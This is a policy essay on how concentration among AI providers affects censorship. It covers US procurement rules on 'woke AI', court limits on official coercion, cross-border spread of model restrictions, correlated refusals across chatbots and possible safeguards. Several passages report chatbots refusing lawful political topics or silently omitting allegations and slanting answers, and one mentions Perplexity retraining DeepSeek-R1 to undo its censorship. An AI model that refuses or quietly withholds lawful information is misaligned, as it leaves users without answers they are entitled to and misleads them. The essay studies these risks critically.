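A government can more easily influence what AI models output if five companies supply most answers than if five hundred do. China does it with hundreds of providers, but this requires a licensing system and a large regulator. The United States has neither for AI models and has instead used its power as a customer.

In July 2025 President Trump signed *Executive Order 14319*, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which tells agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", developers must not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

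The order covers only federal purchases and states that the government "should be hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models" sold privately. Vendors can meet the neutrality principle by disclosing their system prompt, specifications or evaluations, without having to hand over the model's weights. The complaint in the order also has some basis, since one of its examples is an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures such as the Pope and the Founding Fathers.

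But the order is not neutral about ideology, since the only "dogma" it names is diversity, equity and inclusion. It defines this to include the "incorporation" of concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism, both of which social scientists study. A cautious vendor might train its model to avoid these concepts even when they are relevant to a factual question. Trump also wanted the effect to spread beyond government. At the signing, he encouraged "all American companies" to reject "poisonous Marxism" in their technology, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

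The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets purchasing policy for federal agencies, turned the order into instructions in December 2025. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) repeats the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI". Agencies must obtain each model's usage policy, a summary of its training, risks and test results, and a way for staff to report answers that break the principles. They may also ask about system prompts, filters and tests for political bias. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract, and under the executive order the vendor pays for removing the model. The instructions expire after two years unless OMB extends them.

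### How the contract terms changed

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, then spent most of 2026 writing a standard contract clause. The changes between drafts show how much pressure the companies could resist.

An early draft of the GSA's AI procurement clause went well beyond neutrality. Ward & Berry's *Navigating the GSA’s Proposed AI Procurement Clause* quotes a provision that a model "must not refuse to produce data or outputs" because of the provider's "discretionary policies". That would have forced models to say more, but it would still have let officials override a company's judgement about what its model should do. According to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*, the June revision let the government test models without warning, using questions it did not have to disclose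 in advance.

商傳媒's *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見 科技業質疑監管可行性* (2026), a Taiwanese news summary, reports that a trade group representing Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and others called the draft unworkable. The group argued that language models produce probable answers and cannot guarantee accurate ones, and asked for a standard of commercially reasonable efforts.

They got most of what they wanted. According to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), the version that became mandatory on 19 October drops the ban on partisan or ideological judgments and requires "reasonable efforts" to make models accurate and objective. It also caps what a vendor pays for removing a model at 25 per cent of the order concerned. But the government may still test for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend a model at any time.

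Critics of the earlier drafts were relieved by the final clause but still had concerns. In *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026), Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology calls it a better balance, with less opportunity for "political weaponization", though an official could still try to pressure a vendor. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation says she does not know what "unsolicited ideological content" means, and worries that officials could use it as a pretext to reject companies.

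The Pentagon kept the older language. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that the Pentagon, in a memo of 20 October, described compliance with the White House's directives as mandatory and gave purchasing staff contract templates for enforcing the "Unbiased AI Principles".

None of this shows that a provider has removed lawful information from its public chatbot to please the government. A provider could give federal customers their own system prompt and leave everyone else's unchanged. The risk is greater if it complies through post-training, because keeping two sets of weights costs more than keeping one, and if the provider kept only one, the public would get the government's version.

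The outcome also suggests that concentration does not always make companies more obedient. A few large firms are easier for officials to reach, but they may be better able to refuse. Large companies with a joint trade group got the terms softened, which a hundred small vendors might have found harder, and Anthropic could afford to fight the Pentagon in two courts.

### What American courts allow

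The main legal barrier to official pressure is *National Rifle Association v. Vullo*, which the Supreme Court decided unanimously in May 2024. The NRA, a gun-rights group, accused Maria Vullo, then New York's financial regulator, of pressing insurers to stop doing business with it because of its views. According to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides NRA v. Vullo*, Vullo was free to criticise the NRA but could not threaten companies she regulated in order to punish or suppress its advocacy.

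The same principle should protect users of AI models. If an official threatened to investigate a provider's data centres unless its chatbot stopped discussing an allegation, that would resemble the conduct the Court condemned. A speech urging companies to reject Marxism is more like criticism. The Congressional Research Service's *Government Coercion of Private Speech* (2024) describes the courts' task as drawing fine lines between attempts to "convince" and attempts to "coerce".

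Government purchasing is harder to classify as coercion. An agency may normally choose the product it wants, and a tax office has good reason to reject a chatbot that lectures taxpayers about politics. The argument that officials are coercing a company is stronger if they use a contract to change what it tells its other customers, or punish it for speaking out. Judge Lin found this kind of punishment in Anthropic's California case.

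A right against coercion is also difficult to enforce. The Regulatory Review's *A Unanimous Court Sides with the NRA in Free Speech Case* (2024) explains that the Supreme Court assumed the NRA's allegations were true because a lower court had dismissed the case before trial. The Court did not find that Vullo had made the threats. *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo*, an encyclopedia article, records that the appeals court dismissed the suit again in 2025, holding that Vullo was immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

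A month after *Vullo*, in *Murthy v. Missouri*, the Supreme Court held that people who said federal officials had pressed social-media companies to remove their posts could not sue, because they had not shown that the officials caused the removals. A chatbot user would find causation even harder to prove, since the request to the provider and the change to the model may both be secret. The provider is in the best position to sue, but it may prefer to comply.

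### When one country's rules travel

A provider that sells in many countries might apply the strictest country's rules everywhere, because one version of a model is cheaper to train and test than thirty. A user in Canada could then lose access to information because another country had banned it, even if nobody intended to censor Canadians.

Whether a provider's rule affects users in other countries probably depends on how the provider applies it. A filter can easily check the user's country and block an answer only there, but a refusal learned in post-training is copied along with the model's weights. The clearest evidence of restrictions spreading this way therefore comes from Chinese open-weight models, which companies elsewhere now use heavily. Liu and colleagues found that Chinese models refused most requests about political activity in China even when the user wrote in English.

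Users of open weights can sometimes undo censorship built into a model. In February 2025 the search company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek-R1 that it had retrained to answer questions on topics the Chinese government censors. Most users lack the skill to do the same, but they can download the retrained version.

The evidence is mixed on whether providers of closed models apply the strictest rules they face anywhere to all their users. In 2024 Google restricted what Gemini would say about elections around the world, which suggests that a global company may prefer one cautious rule to a separate judgement for each country. But the refusals that Noels and colleagues counted tended to vary with the provider's home audience, most clearly in Russia. If all providers were applying the strictest rules they faced, their refusals should look more alike. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer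 their services in China, the strictest large market, so its rules have little direct effect on them.

### Why five refusals may have one cause

Suppose five providers each have a 20 per cent chance of refusing a certain lawful topic, and each decides independently. The chance that all five refuse is

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.00032

or about one in 3,000. A user who tries all five will almost certainly get an answer. But if one shared cause drives all five, such as a government request or the same underlying model, they refuse together and the chance is 0.2. Each provider refuses as often as before, yet the topic is 625 times as likely to be unavailable everywhere.

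Even an occasional shared cause can account for most of the chance that every provider refuses. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that official pressure makes all five refuse, and that they otherwise decide independently. Each provider's overall chance of refusing is still 20 per cent. The chance that all five refuse is then just over 5 per cent, more than 150 times what it would be if they always decided independently. Adding five more providers under the same pressure would hardly change that chance.

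Researchers have a name for this pattern. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, use "algorithmic monoculture" for a situation in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, studied what it does to the people affected. They call the harm "outcome homogenization": the same person gets a bad result from every decision-maker, like a job applicant whom every employer's software rejects. They measure it with a ratio:

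homogenisation = observed rate at which everyone fails the same person ÷ rate expected if failures were independent

A ratio of 1 means that the failures coincide no more often than they would by chance. In the example with one shared cause, the ratio is 0.2 ÷ 0.00032 = 625.

Their experiments partly support the worry. They trained simple models on credit and census records, giving every model the same examples or giving each its own examples from the same source. Shared examples generally produced more shared failures, which accuracy alone would not have revealed because it was almost the same in both cases.

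Sharing a base model had less consistent effects. In the language experiments, models failed together most when the base model's weights were left unchanged and only a final layer was added, and less when all the weights were retrained. In the image experiments, however, models trained from scratch on one small collection failed together more than those built on a shared base model. By analogy, two chatbots that differ only in their system prompts should refuse many of the same requests, while thorough retraining could make their refusals differ more. But these experiments measured classification errors in older, smaller models, not refusals.

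Newer studies find that models from different companies make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on one set of questions. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations between their errors of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Overlapping web data and similar post-training are possible causes, though some models may also have seen some of the answers in training.

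*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) quantifies the same problem. Ten copies of one model had the forecasting power of about 1.4 independent forecasters, and ten models drawn from four families would have the power of only about 2.2.

These figures depend on what the researchers count as a coincidence. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that some questions are simply hard, so many models will get them wrong without sharing anything important. Similarly, if five providers all refuse to explain how to make nerve gas, the danger of the request explains their agreement. A test for suppression should compare lawful topics that are about equally sensitive and check whether the providers still refuse the same ones.

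No study has yet measured outcome homogenisation for refusals across the leading chatbots. The audits suggest that it is lower between countries than within them, since Chinese and American models avoid different subjects. American providers have the same government, overlapping data and similar customers. A new American provider may therefore improve access to information less than its market share suggests.

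### Whether users can get round a refusal

Many people doubt, with good reason, that any of this is a serious threat. Most private users can switch chatbots for free, and anyone with a decent laptop can run a small open-weight model that no company can alter. People can also still use search engines, newspapers and libraries. A company whose chatbot refuses too much will lose customers to one that answers, and some providers loosened their rules between 2024 and 2025. Small providers can censor too, as China's hundreds of registered services show, so breaking up the large ones would not guarantee that users get answers.

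How well these replies work depends on how people use chatbots. A Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism survey of six countries in the summer of 2025 found that 24 per cent of people used generative AI to look for information each week, but only 6 per cent used it to get news. Both shares had roughly doubled in a year and have probably grown since. Even so, most people in 2025 got their news elsewhere, so a chatbot that did not mention an allegation against a minister would not have kept it from the public.

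Other sources protect only the people who consult them, however, and in the survey only about a third of those who had seen AI-written answers in search results said they often or always clicked through to the sources. Search is also a weaker alternative than it used to be, because the company that runs the largest search engine now puts its own model's answers at the top of the page.

Switching providers works best when a model openly refuses, because a user who gets a fluent answer that omits an allegation has no reason to try another model. According to 商傳媒's summary of Washington Post tests on about 29 sensitive issues, GPT-5.5 gave purely left-leaning arguments on nearly all of them, while Claude Opus 4.8 leaned left 43 per cent of the time, gave both sides 47 per cent of the time and never gave only the right-leaning view. Judgements of what counts as "left" vary, and a slant is not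 the same as suppression. But if the leading models lean the same way, a user who switches between them may find the same arguments missing.

Commercial pressure discourages a provider from refusing common requests much more than rare ones. Suppose a provider has 500 million users, one in 1,000 asks about a certain topic, and a tenth of those leave after a refusal. The provider loses 50,000 users, or 0.01 per cent. If each brings in $50 a year, that is $2.5 million. In 2025 the Pentagon signed AI contracts worth up to $200 million each with four developers. A provider that thought only of money would refuse to discuss the topic if that was necessary to keep such a contract. Users can't count on providers to act against their financial interests, although Anthropic did so when it gave up far more to keep its limits on surveillance and weapons.

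The point about small providers is correct, so critics cannot claim that censorship requires concentration. Concentration does not make censorship inevitable either, but it reduces the number of people who have to agree to it. With five providers, an owner or an official needs very few accomplices, and one company's mistake affects many more users.

### Safeguards for each route

Ball and Hackemann want more competing models and better audits, and Marciniak wants people to have an enforceable right of review. Providers could also publish the rules that govern their models' behaviour. Each of these measures works better against some routes to censorship than others.

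| Safeguard | An owner's preferences | Government pressure | The strictest market's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published behaviour rules | Strong, if they include the system prompt | Weak, unless the provider also lists official requests | Strong, if they state which rules apply in which country |
| Independent audits | Can detect sudden changes | Can detect a pattern, but seldom who caused it | Can compare the same model's answers in different countries |
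| Appeal | Helps if the reviewer is outside the company | Little help if the order binds the company | Can win an exception for users elsewhere |
| Several independent models | Strong | Strong only if some providers are beyond that government's reach | Strong only if some providers do not sell in that market |

Published rules make it harder for a provider to hide a preference. Journalists can test a provider's promise that its chatbot will discuss allegations against politicians of every party, for example. The US Office of Management and Budget's purchasing rules usefully let agencies ask vendors what they have changed to comply with any government other than the US federal one. A public list of such changes should also include those made for the US federal government, since American users have more to fear from their own government's requests than from most foreign ones.

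Audits need an independent auditor. Hickok (2026) criticises the OMB memo for letting vendors evaluate their own models. The GSA's June draft had the opposite weakness. It let the government write the test itself and required it to reveal its methods only if it used a finding of bias against a company. An outside body would be better suited to holding the secret test questions, and it could publish its methods and results after every test.

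Appeals work better against general rules than against single answers. If 500 million users each get one refusal a year, nobody can review them all. Most people would also rather rephrase a question than wait a week for a decision. A newspaper or campaign group could challenge a refusal that affects a whole subject, and an outside panel could require the provider to explain or change the rule. OMB requires vendors to accept complaints, but a general inbox is enough to meet that requirement, so it falls well short of such a system.

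More models help only if they fail for different reasons. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) recommends measuring how models behave, because counting providers can overstate how diverse a group of models is. Noels and colleagues favour having models from different regions and with different outlooks. They prefer encouraging competition to imposing strict content rules, which could themselves restrict expression.

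Adding a provider reduces the risk of censorship more if it is independent of the others. Suppose, as in the earlier calculation, that there is a 5 per cent chance of a government pressing all five providers to refuse a topic. Adding a sixth provider under the same government leaves the chance that every provider refuses at about 5 per cent. Adding one that the government cannot reach, and that refuses the topic 20 per cent of the time for unrelated reasons, cuts the chance to 1 per cent. An open-weight model already on the user's own machine can serve as the independent provider, even if it is weaker than the other five, as long as its developer did not train it to avoid the same topic.
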